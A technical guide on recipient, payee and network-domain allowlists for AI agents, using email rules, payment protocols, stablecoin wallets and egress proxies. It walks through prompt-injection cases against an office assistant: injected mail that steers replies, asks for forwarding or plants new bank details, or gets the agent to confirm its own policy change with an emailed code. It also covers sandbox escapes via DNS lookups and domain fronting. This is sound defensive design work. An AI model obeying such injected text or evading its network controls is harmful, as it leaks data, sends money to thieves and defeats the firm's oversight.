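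The condition also works for bulk and templated mail, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SES*. Amazon's permissions are cumulative, so if the assistant's account has a second policy that allows all sending without conditions, the restricted policy has no effect.

Cloudflare attaches recipient limits to a binding, the connection through which a program hosted there sends mail. *Configure send bindings* describes one setting for a single destination and another for a list of allowed addresses. With a single destination, the program can leave the recipient blank and Cloudflare fills it in. This suits an agent that only reports to its owner, since the model never has to choose an address.

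Without either setting, the program can email any address that the account holder has verified. According to the tutorial *How to send email with Cloudflare Email Service*, this limit applies only until the account sets up general sending, so it's safer to list the allowed recipients. Cloudflare returns an error for a recipient who isn't on the list. Its documentation doesn't make clear whether the check covers Cc and Bcc, but a test email with an unlisted Bcc recipient would settle that.

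AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* explains that the send allowlist for its agent mailboxes covers replies, forwards and saved drafts. The list takes effect once it has an entry, which implies that deleting the last approved address could let the agent email anyone. A match on one inbox's list also overrides the organisation's lists, so approving gmail.com for a single inbox would cancel a company-wide block on it for that inbox.

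### A Nylas rule that outsiders can get past

Nylas introduced rules for outgoing mail in April 2026 (*Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts*, 2026). The rules check the To, Cc and Bcc fields and the envelope. When a blocking rule matches, Nylas rejects the message with error 403, delivers it to no one and keeps no sent copy. If Nylas can't look up a list that the rule needs, it also rejects the message, but with error 503, meaning the program should try again later.

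A rule that checks against a list works well for blocking a few known recipients, such as a competitor. It works less well as an allowlist, because it can test whether a recipient is on the list but not whether a recipient is missing from it. The workaround is to write an `is_not` condition for each approved domain and block the message if the conditions hold. Nylas' *Policies, Rules, and Lists* defines `is_not` as true only when no recipient matches the value, so one Northgate address makes `is_not northgate.example` false, whoever else is on the email.

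Nylas staff have published two ways of joining these conditions. Muhammad, in *Allowlists and Blocklists for Agent Mailboxes*, joins them with "all" to filter incoming mail, which works because each incoming email has one sender. Barraclough, in *Agent Rules and Policies*, joins them with "any" to restrict outgoing mail. If the office assistant's firm approved Northgate's domain and its own, the definition implies these results for outgoing mail:

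| Recipients | Joined with "any" | Joined with "all" | What an allowlist should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Blocked | Sent | Send |
| Northgate and a colleague | Sent | Sent | Send |
| An outsider | Blocked | Blocked | Block |
| Northgate and an outsider | Blocked | Sent | Block |
| Northgate, a colleague and an outsider | Sent | Sent | Block |

The "any" version blocks ordinary mail to Northgate, so the firm would soon notice and might switch to "all". That version seems to work, but it lets an email go to an outsider as long as an approved recipient is also on it, as happened with the postmark-mcp copies. The product may behave differently from its written definition, so the firm should test a message with one approved and one outside address before relying on either rule.

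If the wrapper sends a separate message to each recipient, the "all" version works as intended, because "nobody on this email is at Northgate" and "this recipient isn't at Northgate" then mean the same thing. That version still wouldn't stop a tampered tool from adding a blind copy after the wrapper runs. A rule can hold only 50 conditions, and a second rule wouldn't extend the list, because each would block the domains the other approves.

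Nylas' *Agent Account Rules and Lists API Cookbook* offers the alternative of keeping the allowlist in the firm's own code. This handles mixed recipients correctly as long as all mail goes through that code. But Nylas (2026) also lets an account holder set a password for sending over SMTP from an ordinary mail program, and an agent that can run code and finds this password could bypass the firm's code. Nylas' own rules should still apply because they cover envelope recipients, which is a reason to keep both the rules and the code.

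A Nylas rule has no effect until the firm attaches it to a workspace, which is a group of agent mailboxes. Unassigned new mailboxes go into a default workspace, so the firm should attach the rule there too. A Nylas guide instead describes outgoing rules as applying to the whole application, but attaching them to every workspace is safe either way.

### Chat channels

In a chat service the destination is usually a channel, and approving a channel approves everybody in it, including people who join later. Slack, for example, lets firms share a channel with another company or invite individual guests. If the firm approves its purchasing channel while only staff are in it, and someone later invites Northgate's sales representative, the assistant's next comment on Northgate's prices goes to Northgate, even though the list hasn't changed. The representative may also be able to read older messages.

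The check should look up a channel's members each time the assistant posts, and block the message if they include an outsider whom the allowlist entry doesn't permit. It's simpler to keep one channel for internal matters and a separate one for each supplier. The entry should use the channel's permanent ID, because people rename channels and reuse old names.

Slack's permissions partly limit where a bot can post. A bot with the `chat:write` permission can post in channels it belongs to, and `chat:write.public` adds public channels it hasn't joined. Without the second permission, the bot's memberships act as its allowlist, although anyone who can invite the bot can lengthen the list. An incoming webhook, a secret URL that posts messages to one fixed channel, is more restrictive. None of these limits stops a message from leaking data through a link preview. Preventing that requires a rule about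 URLs.

### Three emails to the office assistant

Northgate, a known supplier, emails from billing@northgate.example with a question about the invoice and copies in a haulage company. Nylas advises taking the recipients of a reply from the original email's From and Reply-To fields, so that the model only writes the text. The sender can set the Reply-To address, so a forger could put Northgate in From and their own address in Reply-To. The wrapper must therefore still check the final address against the allowlist. Here it is Northgate's billing address, which is on the list, so the reply goes out.

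If the model had tried to reply to all, the haulier's address would have failed the check. Nylas recommends refusing the whole message in that case. Silently dropping the haulier would also keep the mail from reaching it, but the firm would not learn that something had tried to add a recipient. After the refusal, the assistant can try again with Northgate alone.

Nylas can also limit an agent to replies, but that setting doesn't replace the recipient check, because Nylas counts any message that refers to an earlier one as a reply, whoever the recipients are.

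Fenwick Labels, a supplier new to the firm, sends a quote and asks how many labels the firm needs. A rule that allowed replies to anyone who emails the assistant would also allow replies to attackers. The wrapper therefore saves the reply as a draft, and somebody at the firm decides whether to send it once or approve the address. Fenwick might wait overnight. To make the wait less awkward, the firm can send a fixed acknowledgement that contains nothing written by the model, from which a stranger learns only that the mailbox works.

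Keeping a recipient allowlist would be too slow for an agent whose job is to write to strangers, such as a sales tool. For these agents, Nylas instead suggests volume limits, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. Volume limits are much weaker protection than an allowlist, because a cap of 50 emails an hour, Nylas's suggested starting point, would still allow a single email that leaks the customer list.

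Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the Northgate correspondence to an auditor, and the model obeys. The wrapper refuses because the auditor's address isn't on the list. It should refuse outright instead of putting the message in the approval queue with Fenwick's reply, because the attacker has already supplied a plausible reason that a busy person might accept. Somebody should also look at the email that prompted the attempt.

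An attacker may use the injected text to try other routes, such as a blind copy on the next reply to Northgate, a meeting invitation with the thread pasted into the notes, or a shared document. The list stops these only if the firm has connected it to each of those tools.

### When the attacker is already on the list

A thief who gets into Northgate's mailbox, or a Northgate salesperson who wants to know what Fenwick charges, can write to the assistant from billing@northgate.example and ask it, openly or in hidden text, to include Fenwick's latest quote in its reply. The reply goes to an approved address, so it passes every recipient check. An outsider can also use injected text to get the assistant to send a harmful message to an approved recipient, such as one cancelling the Northgate order.

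The firm can reduce the damage by limiting the data the assistant can access. If the assistant answers Northgate in a session that contains only Northgate's correspondence, and has no tool to search the rest, it can't disclose Fenwick's quote. This is a milder form of the rule David C passes on, since the assistant keeps its tools but loses access to other suppliers' data. However, it can't compare quotes and write to suppliers in the same session. A person can also approve attachments before they go out.

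Fake payment instructions are harder to contain this way. If the thief writes from Northgate's real mailbox to announce a new bank account, the sender is genuine and the assistant can act on the message without any other supplier's data. The firm has to catch the fraud when it checks the payee.

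## Payee lists for bank transfers, cards and digital wallets

A payment instruction contains a payee, the person or firm meant to get the money, and an account number, which determines who gets it. The thief in Northgate Paper's mailbox wants the firm to keep the payee but change the account number, so a payee list has to pair each payee with an account number.

Each entry on the payee list should tie one supplier to one account. It needs the supplier's ID in the firm's books, the legal name on the account, the full account number, and a note of who confirmed the number and how. If the list contained only names, a request to pay "Northgate Paper" at a thief's account would pass the check. A list of bare account numbers would stop that payment, but it would let the assistant pay Northgate's invoice into another listed supplier's account.

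The easiest way to enforce the binding between a supplier and its account is to leave the account number out of the payment tool's inputs. The model supplies a supplier ID, an invoice number and an amount, and the software looks up the account, so the model can't direct a payment to an account number it read in an email. The software should also write the payment reference, because attackers can use that field to leak data.

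The party that picks the receiving account varies with the payment method, and so does the identifier that belongs on the list:

| Payment method | Who picks the receiving account | What an entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The payer | Legal name on the account and full account number |
| Card | The merchant's payment processor, from its own records | The merchant's ID with that processor |
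| Stablecoin transfer | The payer | Full wallet address, network and token |
| x402, a way for websites to charge for access | The seller, each time it asks for money | The seller's domain and a wallet address that somebody confirmed earlier |

### Bank transfers

Most banks let customers save payees as beneficiaries, each with a name and an account number. Some business accounts also let an administrator restrict a user to paying saved beneficiaries. Where the bank offers this, the assistant should have a login that can pay existing beneficiaries but can't add any. The bank then enforces the list even if the firm's own software fails, much as a rule at the email sending service blocks messages the wrapper failed to stop.

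Some banks delay or limit the first payments to a new beneficiary. A firm can apply the same rule in its own software, for example by waiting three working days before first paying any new account. The wait gives staff time to phone the supplier, and the real supplier time to notice that a thief is using its mailbox. It only helps if someone acts during it, so the software should alert a person when it begins. The model must have no way to shorten the wait, however urgent the invoice seems.

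#### Name checks

Before sending a transfer, the payer's bank can ask the receiving bank whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the account. In the UK, this service is called Confirmation of Payee (Frontier Economics, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, 2026).

The EU equivalent is Verification of Payee, which payment providers in the eurozone have had to run since 9 October 2025 (Kirchmann, *Verification of Payee*). The payer's bank sends the name and account number entered by the payer to the payee's bank. The payee's bank then returns one of four results, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The table shows each result's share in Luxembourg and a sensible response for the assistant's software when somebody proposes a new account. The shares come from the first results in *Verification of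 Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* by ABBL, the country's bankers' association.

| Result | Share of checks | What the software should do with a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 60% | Continue to the phone call and the waiting period |
| Close match | 19% | Show a person both names |
| No match | 14% | Refuse the account and tell a person |
| Verification not possible | 7% | Treat the name as unchecked |

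A close match covers minor differences. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* mentions punctuation, word order and company suffixes such as GmbH. After a close match, the payer's bank also receives the account holder's full name. To finish the job, a model could copy that name into the payment, submit it again and get a full match. The name must therefore come from the firm's list, and the software must not let the model retry with another one.

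PKO Bank Polski adds that the payer remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. If the assistant acts for the payer, a language model makes that decision unless the firm puts it into ordinary code or gives it to a person.

In Luxembourg, two in five payee name checks did not return a full match. Fraud presumably explains very few of these results. Trading names and outdated records are likelier causes, and ABBL's *Payments* (2025) repeats the advice that consumers update their saved beneficiaries. If a firm stopped the assistant at every imperfect result, staff would soon approve payments without looking. It makes more sense to run the check when somebody adds an account, correct the stored name then, and treat any later mismatch as a reason to stop.

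#### What the official figures show

Official figures mostly measure how many payments the checks cover. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that over 320 UK organisations offer Confirmation of Payee and that banks run over 2 million checks a day. It also reports that the service covers more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system. The regulator's managing director, David Geale, calls the service a significant success in preventing fraud, but the regulator doesn't estimate how much fraud it prevented.

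Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to reimburse many victims of scams in which somebody tricks them into making a transfer. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* cites estimates by Frontier Economics that this policy reduced losses by £73 million a year and led to nearly 35,000 fewer scams. These estimates are for the reimbursement policy, so they are not evidence that name checks work.

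There is even less evidence from the EU. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports more than 2,700 participants in the scheme. At a meeting recorded in the ECB's *Instant retail payments in euro* (2025), the chair welcomed the quick roll-out, and members said some experiences had been more satisfactory than others.

So the case for name checks rests on how they work. They should stop a thief who uses an account in his own name. They are weaker against a thief who registers a company with almost the same name as Northgate and opens an account for it, because the bank compares names but doesn't check which company the firm owes. The figures also describe people reading warnings. A firm should ask its bank whether it runs the same check on payments that arrive from software.

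### Cards

With a bank transfer, the payer's bank sends money to an account, whereas with a card, the merchant's processor collects the money and pays it into the account it has on file for that merchant. A new account number on an invoice therefore can't redirect a card payment. The invoice can still link to a different merchant's checkout page, so the firm has to limit which merchants can charge the card.

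Every merchant that takes cards has a four-digit category code, and many issuers of business cards can decline charges outside chosen categories. A category limit blocks the assistant's card at casinos and electronics shops, but not at a stationery seller set up by a thief. For a tighter limit, the firm can give each supplier its own virtual card number that works only at that merchant, with a monthly ceiling. Approving a marketplace may mean approving every seller on it, so marketplaces need lower ceilings or a person's approval.

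#### Tokens for one merchant and one purchase

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, limits the payment credential itself. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how a purchase in ChatGPT works:

1. The buyer checks out with a card saved in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor, or to the merchant's own card vault, along with a set of limits called an allowance.
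3. The processor or vault returns a token, which stands in for the card.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant to complete the checkout.

The allowance has six fields: a reason (which must be "one_time"), a maximum amount, a currency, a checkout session, a merchant ID and an expiry time. OpenAI's page gives a September 2025 version of the protocol. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists the same six fields and defines the merchant ID as the identifier of the merchant authorised to use the token. Its example uses a January 2026 version. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page links to a specification dated April 2026.

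Tying a payment token to a merchant ID restricts it more firmly than tying it to a name. In the processor Adyen's *Delegated Payment Spec*, for example, the ID is the merchant's Adyen account. A token stolen from Northgate's checkout therefore shouldn't work at another shop, and it expires soon. OpenAI leaves settlement to the merchant and its processor, so the buyer relies on the processor to have checked who owns the bank account behind the ID. A merchant that runs its own vault enforces the limits on its own charges, which may be why OpenAI allows this only for merchants that meet the card industry's top security level.

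The allowance does not limit which merchants the agent may choose. If injected text sends the assistant to a thief's shop, and the shop has a real account with a processor, the token will validly authorise payment to the thief. The firm's software has to compare the merchant ID with its own list before it requests a token. The ID on that list should come from an earlier, confirmed purchase, because the seller supplies the one in the current checkout.

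### Google's AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), at version 0.2, includes a payee list. Google is donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Working groups there will continue the standardisation (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*).

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and counts every language model involved as a potential attacker. AP2 instead relies for protection on mandates, which are signed records of what the user allowed. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. If not, they sign an "open" mandate with rules in advance, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for the actual purchase.

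AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines separate rules for which payees are allowed, the range for each payment, the total spent and how often the agent may pay. An open mandate for the office assistant could permit one payment a month to Northgate's online shop, up to twelve times, within a yearly budget. The credential provider, the service holding the user's card or wallet, has to check the closed mandate against these rules before it releases any payment details. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code for this check, even where a language model handles the provider's other communication. The provider should therefore refuse if the agent's model is tricked into requesting a payment to a payee who isn't on the list.

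AP2 describes a payee by an ID, a name and an optional website, but no account number. That works for cards because the processor knows the account. Bank transfers are only on AP2's roadmap, and they would need something else to link Northgate's ID to its IBAN.

The matching rule also doesn't define what counts as the same payee. It only requires the payee to be on the allowed list. The schema requires an ID, but the sample list contains only a name and a website. A developer who copied the sample and compared names would approve any shop that calls itself Northgate Paper. The comparison should use the ID, and someone should first confirm that the ID belongs to Northgate.

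AP2 counts payment amounts in cents, so 19900 means $199. But its sample range has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, and its sample budget is 1000.00 with no unit stated. If one program writes a budget in cents and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too high. A test payment just over the intended limit would reveal the error.

The shopping agent drafts the mandate, including the payee, and the user approves it on a screen that involves no language model. If the draft names a thief's shop and the user signs it, every later check will pass. An older page, AP2's *Privacy and Security*, notes that the credential provider may have no direct relationship with the merchant and must rely on the shopping agent, so it may be unable to spot the substitution.

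AP2's *Glossary* mentions dynamic linking, a European requirement that ties the payer's approval to details of the transaction such as its amount and payee. An approval to pay Northgate therefore can't be reused to pay somebody else. This protection depends on what the approver sees, so the screen should show the payee's details in full, as it should for a new list entry.

### Stablecoin wallets

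A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC and the euro token EURC, offers wallets for AI agents and enforces the wallets' limits itself, so a request that breaks a limit fails whatever the model wrote. If the owner sets no limit, the default is 100 USDC a month. The default seems to apply to each blockchain separately, so a wallet used on three blockchains might be able to spend 300 USDC a month.

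The owner can add two kinds of allowlist, each for a single blockchain. A recipient list limits who can receive transfers. A contract list limits which contracts (programs on the blockchain) the agent can call. Circle recommends a transfer limit plus a contract list on every blockchain the agent uses. That combination doesn't restrict who gets paid, because an ordinary transfer doesn't need the USDC contract to be on the list. With only these two rules, the office assistant could send its whole monthly limit to a stranger, so the recipient list matters more for paying suppliers.

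The contract list also has a gap involving approvals. An approval lets another address, the spender, take tokens from the wallet later, and some services need one. Circle's list checks which contract the agent calls, and for a USDC approval that is the USDC contract itself. If that contract is on the list, the agent can approve any spender unless a recipient rule forbids it. The new rules also don't cancel old approvals, which a spender can use without going through Circle. The firm should revoke old approvals before relying on the list, and then approve only the amount each service needs.

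Changing a policy requires a one-time code, which Circle sends to the email address used for the agent's session. This is a good safeguard if a person reads that mailbox, but the office assistant reads the firm's email. If the code arrives there, an attacker could inject text instructing the assistant to request a new recipient rule, look up the code and confirm the change itself. The address should belong to a mailbox that the agent can't open.

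Editing a list also leaves a brief gap, because the owner has to reset the rules for that blockchain and then re-enter the ones worth keeping. The recipient list is presumably gone in between, so the agent should stop until the change is finished. The rules don't work on test networks, where tokens have no value, so the firm has to test them with small amounts of real money.

### When the seller supplies the address

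With x402, named after the web's "payment required" status code, a website answers a request with a price and a wallet address. The agent's software signs a payment to that address and repeats the request. The agent therefore gets the payment address from the seller at the time of sale, and may never have dealt with that seller before.

A web address doesn't prove who owns a wallet. If an attacker alters the site's response, or if injected text leads the agent to the attacker's own site, the payment goes to the attacker and still conforms to the standard. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, Google has released an extension that connects AP2 to x402. An AP2 payee list could then limit which sellers the agent can pay, but its entries contain no wallet address. The firm's software would still have to check that the address in the payment demand belongs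 to the seller named in the mandate.

For regular sellers, the firm can store each domain with its wallet address and refuse a payment when the address changes. This will occasionally block a seller who has switched wallets. A list is harder to keep for an agent that buys small pieces of data from hundreds of sites. Circle supports x402 payments as small as a millionth of a dollar, which is too little to justify phoning a seller. The main protection for these purchases is a low total limit. The wallet should hold no more than the firm is prepared to lose, and it should be separate from the one that pays suppliers.

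### An invoice with new bank details

Northgate's October invoice comes from its usual address and is for €1,840, the normal amount. At the bottom is a new IBAN, with a note that Northgate has changed banks. The paying firm has Northgate's old account on its list, with a ceiling of €2,500 a month.

The assistant reads the invoice and asks to pay Northgate €1,840. If the tool takes no account number, the software uses the old account on file. If the message is a fraud, the money would still reach Northgate. If the change is real, the old account may have closed, and the payment would probably come back. The software should therefore compare the IBAN on the invoice with the one on file and hold the payment when they differ.

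If the tool does accept an account number, the model will probably copy the new IBAN into the call. The number passes the check-digit test, but the account list rejects it. This result doesn't reveal whether Northgate has really changed banks, so somebody might now run a name check on the new account. The amount is under the ceiling, as a careful thief would make sure. The same three checks give these results in other versions of the story:

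| What has happened | Account list | Name check | Amount cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual, old account | Allows | Match | Allows |
| Northgate really has a new account | Blocks | Match | Allows |
| A thief uses a personal account | Blocks | No match | Allows |
| A thief has set up a company called Northgate Paper | Blocks | Match or close match | Allows |
| Somebody approved the thief's company account last month | Allows | Match or close match | Allows |
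| A thief in the mailbox sends a bill for €18,400 to the old account | Allows | Match | Blocks |

These checks can give identical results for a genuine change and a well-prepared theft, and tuning them won't help because they can't establish whether Northgate sent the message. Emailing Northgate to ask won't settle it either, since an attacker inside its mailbox can answer. Somebody has to phone Northgate on a number the firm had before the invoice arrived. It's better to ask Northgate to read out its new IBAN than to read out the one on the invoice and ask whether it's correct, since a busy clerk may just say yes.

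If Northgate confirms the change, a person replaces the old entry instead of adding a second one, and the waiting period begins, so the October payment will be a few days late. If Northgate knows nothing about the change, someone else is using its mailbox, and the firm should stop acting on mail from there until Northgate has fixed the problem.

All of this depends on the assistant being unable to edit supplier records. If it could, the thief's line on the invoice might prompt it to update Northgate's bank details and then pay the invoice. Each call would look routine, and the payment would pass the account list because the update had just changed that list.

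### Why the list needs a cap

The last two rows of the table show that a cap limits the loss when a thief's account is already on the list or an approved account is about to be paid the wrong amount. If the thief's account gets onto the list and Northgate doesn't complain about unpaid bills for two months, a cap of €2,500 a month limits the loss to about €5,000.

A spending cap can't replace a payee list, because any cap high enough to pay Northgate's real invoices would also allow the thief's €1,840 one. The cap limits how much each theft can take but doesn't make theft harder, and without a list, anyone who can email the assistant could attempt it.

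A cap on each payment alone is easy to get around, because a thief can split €24,000 into ten payments of €2,400. Circle asks for limits per payment, day, week and month. A monthly limit that restarts on the first lets a thief take the full amount on the 31st and again the next day, so a rolling 30-day window is safer. The software should count a payment when it sends the request, as Circle does with approvals. If it waited for the bank's confirmation, several payments could pass the check before any of them counted.

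Separate ceilings for each supplier also let the total budget grow without anyone deciding to raise it. With twelve suppliers at €2,500 a month each, the assistant can spend €30,000 a month, and each new supplier adds another €2,500. The payment provider Dakota therefore only adds a payee to an agent's spending rule if the rule also has a ceiling across all payees, either on the total amount or on the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee needs no such ceiling, since it can only reduce what the agent can spend.

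If the office assistant's normal bills come to about €10,000 a month, it could have an overall monthly limit of €12,000. The tightest limit for an ordinary invoice is the amount of the order it belongs to. If somebody at the firm ordered forty boxes for €1,840, the software can refuse to pay more than that without asking that person, however much of the monthly limit is left.

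## How a network domain allowlist works

One of the first entries on the office assistant's allowlist let it retrieve pages from the tax authority's website. With email and payments, the destination is an argument of the tool call, so the firm's software can check it before the tool runs. That check isn't enough for an agent that runs code, because a script can build an address while it runs, so the address never appears in the tool call. The firm also has to check the network traffic, whichever program produced it.

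An egress proxy is a server that all traffic leaving an agent's environment must pass through and that applies the domain list. Programs usually find the proxy through a setting, which a malicious script can ignore, so the environment has to block every other way out. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that does this for the shell commands it runs. On Linux, according to Anthropic, these commands run in a separate network compartment with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. A script that ignores the proxy fails to connect, but so do some legitimate programs, including most database clients, even when their host is on the list.

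### One request, step by step

Suppose the assistant runs a script that opens https://rates.taxoffice.example/vat?year=2026. The "https" means that the script and the website encrypt what they send each other, so a filter between them can read only part of it. The request takes five steps:

1. The script or the proxy looks up rates.taxoffice.example in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to get the server's IP address, the number that the network uses for delivery. A filter on lookups can read the whole host name and refuse to answer. It learns nothing about the page.
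2. The script connects to the proxy and asks it, unencrypted, for a connection to rates.taxoffice.example on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. The proxy can compare the name and port with its list. It then either opens the connection or returns an error, typically code 403.
3. The script and the website start TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. The script's first message normally includes the server's name, still unencrypted, because one machine may hold many websites and has to choose the right certificate. The proxy can check that this name matches the one in step 2.
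4. The script sends its request through the encrypted connection. The request has a method (here GET, which asks for a page), the path and query /vat?year=2026, some headers and sometimes a body of data. The proxy can measure how much the script sends and cut it off above a limit, but it can't tell a tax query from a customer list.
5. The website sends its encrypted reply. The proxy can measure that too, but it can't search the page for injected instructions.

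An ordinary proxy therefore makes its last informed decision in step 3, before the script requests anything from the website. To apply a rule about methods or paths, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic in step 4.

### Four ways to filter

| Filter | What it compares with the list | What can get past it | Rules on method and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The server's numeric address | Other websites at an approved address | No |
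| Name lookup | The name in the DNS question | A connection straight to a numeric address | No |
| TLS server name | The name in the handshake | A script that gives a false name | No |
| Decrypting proxy | The whole request | Data inside a request that the rules allow | Yes |

Anthropic's template for running Claude Code in a container filters by IP address, according to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*. IP filtering works for every kind of traffic and needs no support from the program. But large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses, so approving the tax office's address may also approve an attacker's site. Addresses also change without notice, and the firewall then blocks the tax office's site until somebody updates the list.

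A lookup filter answers DNS queries only for listed names. This stops ordinary programs from reaching unlisted names, because they need the answer to connect. A script that already contains a numeric address doesn't need a lookup, so the firm also has to block every address that the filter hasn't given out.

A filter on TLS server names reads the name as the traffic passes, so it works even for programs that aren't set up to use a proxy. But the program supplies the name, so an attacker's script could give the tax office's name while connecting to the attacker's address. The filter can prevent this by looking up the name itself and connecting to the resulting address instead of the one the script chose. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer addition to TLS, hides the real name, so the filter has to either refuse connections that use it or allow them without checking the real name.

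Domain fronting can defeat both a TLS filter and an ordinary proxy. It relies on a hosting network that serves many sites from the same machines. The script names an approved site in steps 2 and 3, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. Some hosting networks reject such mismatches, but the firm can't count on it. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the list, and suggests a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs stronger protection.

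#### Decrypting proxies

A decrypting proxy answers the script's handshake using its own certificate for the tax office's name. The firm has to configure the agent's environment to trust that certificate. The proxy then decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it on through a second encrypted connection to the real website. It can also prevent domain fronting by comparing the site named inside the request with the one named in the handshake.

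NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, has a proxy of this kind. In the format that NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* sets out, the office assistant's entry for the tax office might look like this:

```
endpoints:
  - host: rates.taxoffice.example
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    enforcement: enforce
    rules:
      - allow:
          method: GET
          path: /vat
          query:
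            year: { any: ["2025", "2026"] }
binaries:
  - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

This lets one program, curl, retrieve one page for either of two years. The line `protocol: rest` turns on the inspection. Without it, OpenShell checks only the destination and the calling program and doesn't read the rest of the request, as in the sample entry for installing Python packages in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. Setting `enforcement` to `audit` logs a forbidden request but lets it through. The schema gives no default for `enforcement`, and one of its sample entries omits the line, so it's safer to write it every time. The schema also doesn't specify what happens to a request with an extra, unlisted query parameter, so the firm should test that.

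Naming a program in an allowlist entry gives limited protection. An entry for a package installer doesn't let a stray script use the same destination, but injected text can get the agent to run an allowed program such as curl as easily as the user can.

Decryption lets the proxy read every password and key that passes through it, so an attacker who gets into the proxy gets them all. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, and some connections require the program to present its own certificate, which the proxy can't do for it. OpenShell lets administrators skip decryption in these cases, but then the proxy can't apply its method and path rules.

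A proxy that decrypts traffic can also keep access keys away from the agent. Claude Code has an experimental setting that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real key, which the proxy inserts only in requests to approved hosts. A script that sent its copy to an outsider would reveal only the placeholder. Anthropic notes that this setting doesn't filter the content of requests, so it adds no method or path rules.

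### Why lookups need the list too

A DNS lookup can leak data even if no connection follows. A lookup of any name under outsider.test normally reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. A script could put a private detail in the name it looks up, and an attacker who owns the domain could read it in that server's log. The proxy can't block this because the script never requests a connection through it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, researchers showed in March 2026 that name lookups could carry data out of the restricted "sandbox" mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's code interpreter. AWS considered this intended behaviour and changed its documentation to clarify that the mode allows lookups.

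The remedy is to give the agent's environment no DNS access and have the proxy look up a name only after finding it on the allowlist. If the proxy looked up every name before checking the list, its lookups would leak the data. Claude Code's proxy checks the list first, and its sandbox also blocks UDP, which carries most DNS lookups.

When OpenAI's Codex runs on a user's own computer, it has an optional proxy that supports SOCKS5, a general-purpose protocol for relaying traffic. The proxy relays UDP traffic over SOCKS5 by default, and *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) gives DNS as an example of such traffic. A firm whose programs don't need UDP relaying can turn it off.

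A sandbox test should include a DNS lookup as well as a check that opening a forbidden website gives an error. From inside the sandbox, the tester should look up a made-up name under a domain the firm owns and check that the query never reaches that domain's DNS server.

### Names that point to a private address

The owner of a domain can point its name to any IP address, even one inside somebody else's network. The loopback address 127.0.0.1 always means the machine itself. Addresses that start with 10 belong to private networks, such as an office's. Machines rented from a cloud company often fetch their settings, sometimes including access keys, from the link-local address 169.254.169.254.

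The proxy usually runs outside the sandbox and can reach servers that the agent can't. If an approved name points to the firm's accounting server, the proxy may fetch a page from that server for the agent. To exploit this, an attacker needs a name that the list accepts, which could be one under a wildcard for a cloud host or a supplier's domain whose settings the attacker has changed.

The proxy should therefore check the address after the lookup and refuse private ones unless the firm has approved that exact address. It should then connect to the address it checked, because if it looks up the name again, the domain's owner can answer first with a public address and then with a private one, a trick known as DNS rebinding. Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which recommends further controls lower in the network for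 anyone who expects hostile DNS.

Products differ in which addresses they refuse. Codex's proxy blocks loopback, link-local and private addresses by default. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to loopback addresses, link-local addresses or the machine's own addresses, but it connects to private ranges such as those starting with 10. This suits firms that keep internal websites at those addresses, but it would also let the proxy reach the accounting server in the example. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to. It still skips the check when it forwards traffic to a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the name and needs its own rule. In OpenShell, an administrator can approve private addresses for an endpoint, but not loopback or link-local ones.

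### What a GET-only rule stops

In an example attack on Codex described by OpenAI, a user asks the agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The report contains a command that sends the latest commit message, a developer's note about a change, to an outside server. The command uses POST, the method for submitting data. Codex's cloud version can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD (which requests only a page's headers) and OPTIONS (which asks what the server supports). The command would then fail even if the outside server were on the domain allowlist.

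Limiting an agent to GET requests is most useful on approved hosts, where a domain list allows both reading and writing. The limit blocks most writing, because services normally require POST or PUT to publish a package, open a public bug report or upload a file.

But data can still leave in the URL, as with the office assistant's web look-ups. The table shows how three kinds of rule handle five requests. The request rules are those in the OpenShell entry above.

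| Request | Domain list alone | GET-only rule alone | Domain, method, path and query rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET the tax office's VAT page for 2026 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| GET the same page, with the firm's bank balance in place of the year | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| GET a page at outsider.test, with the balance in the URL | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| POST a file to the tax office | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
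| POST a file to outsider.test | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

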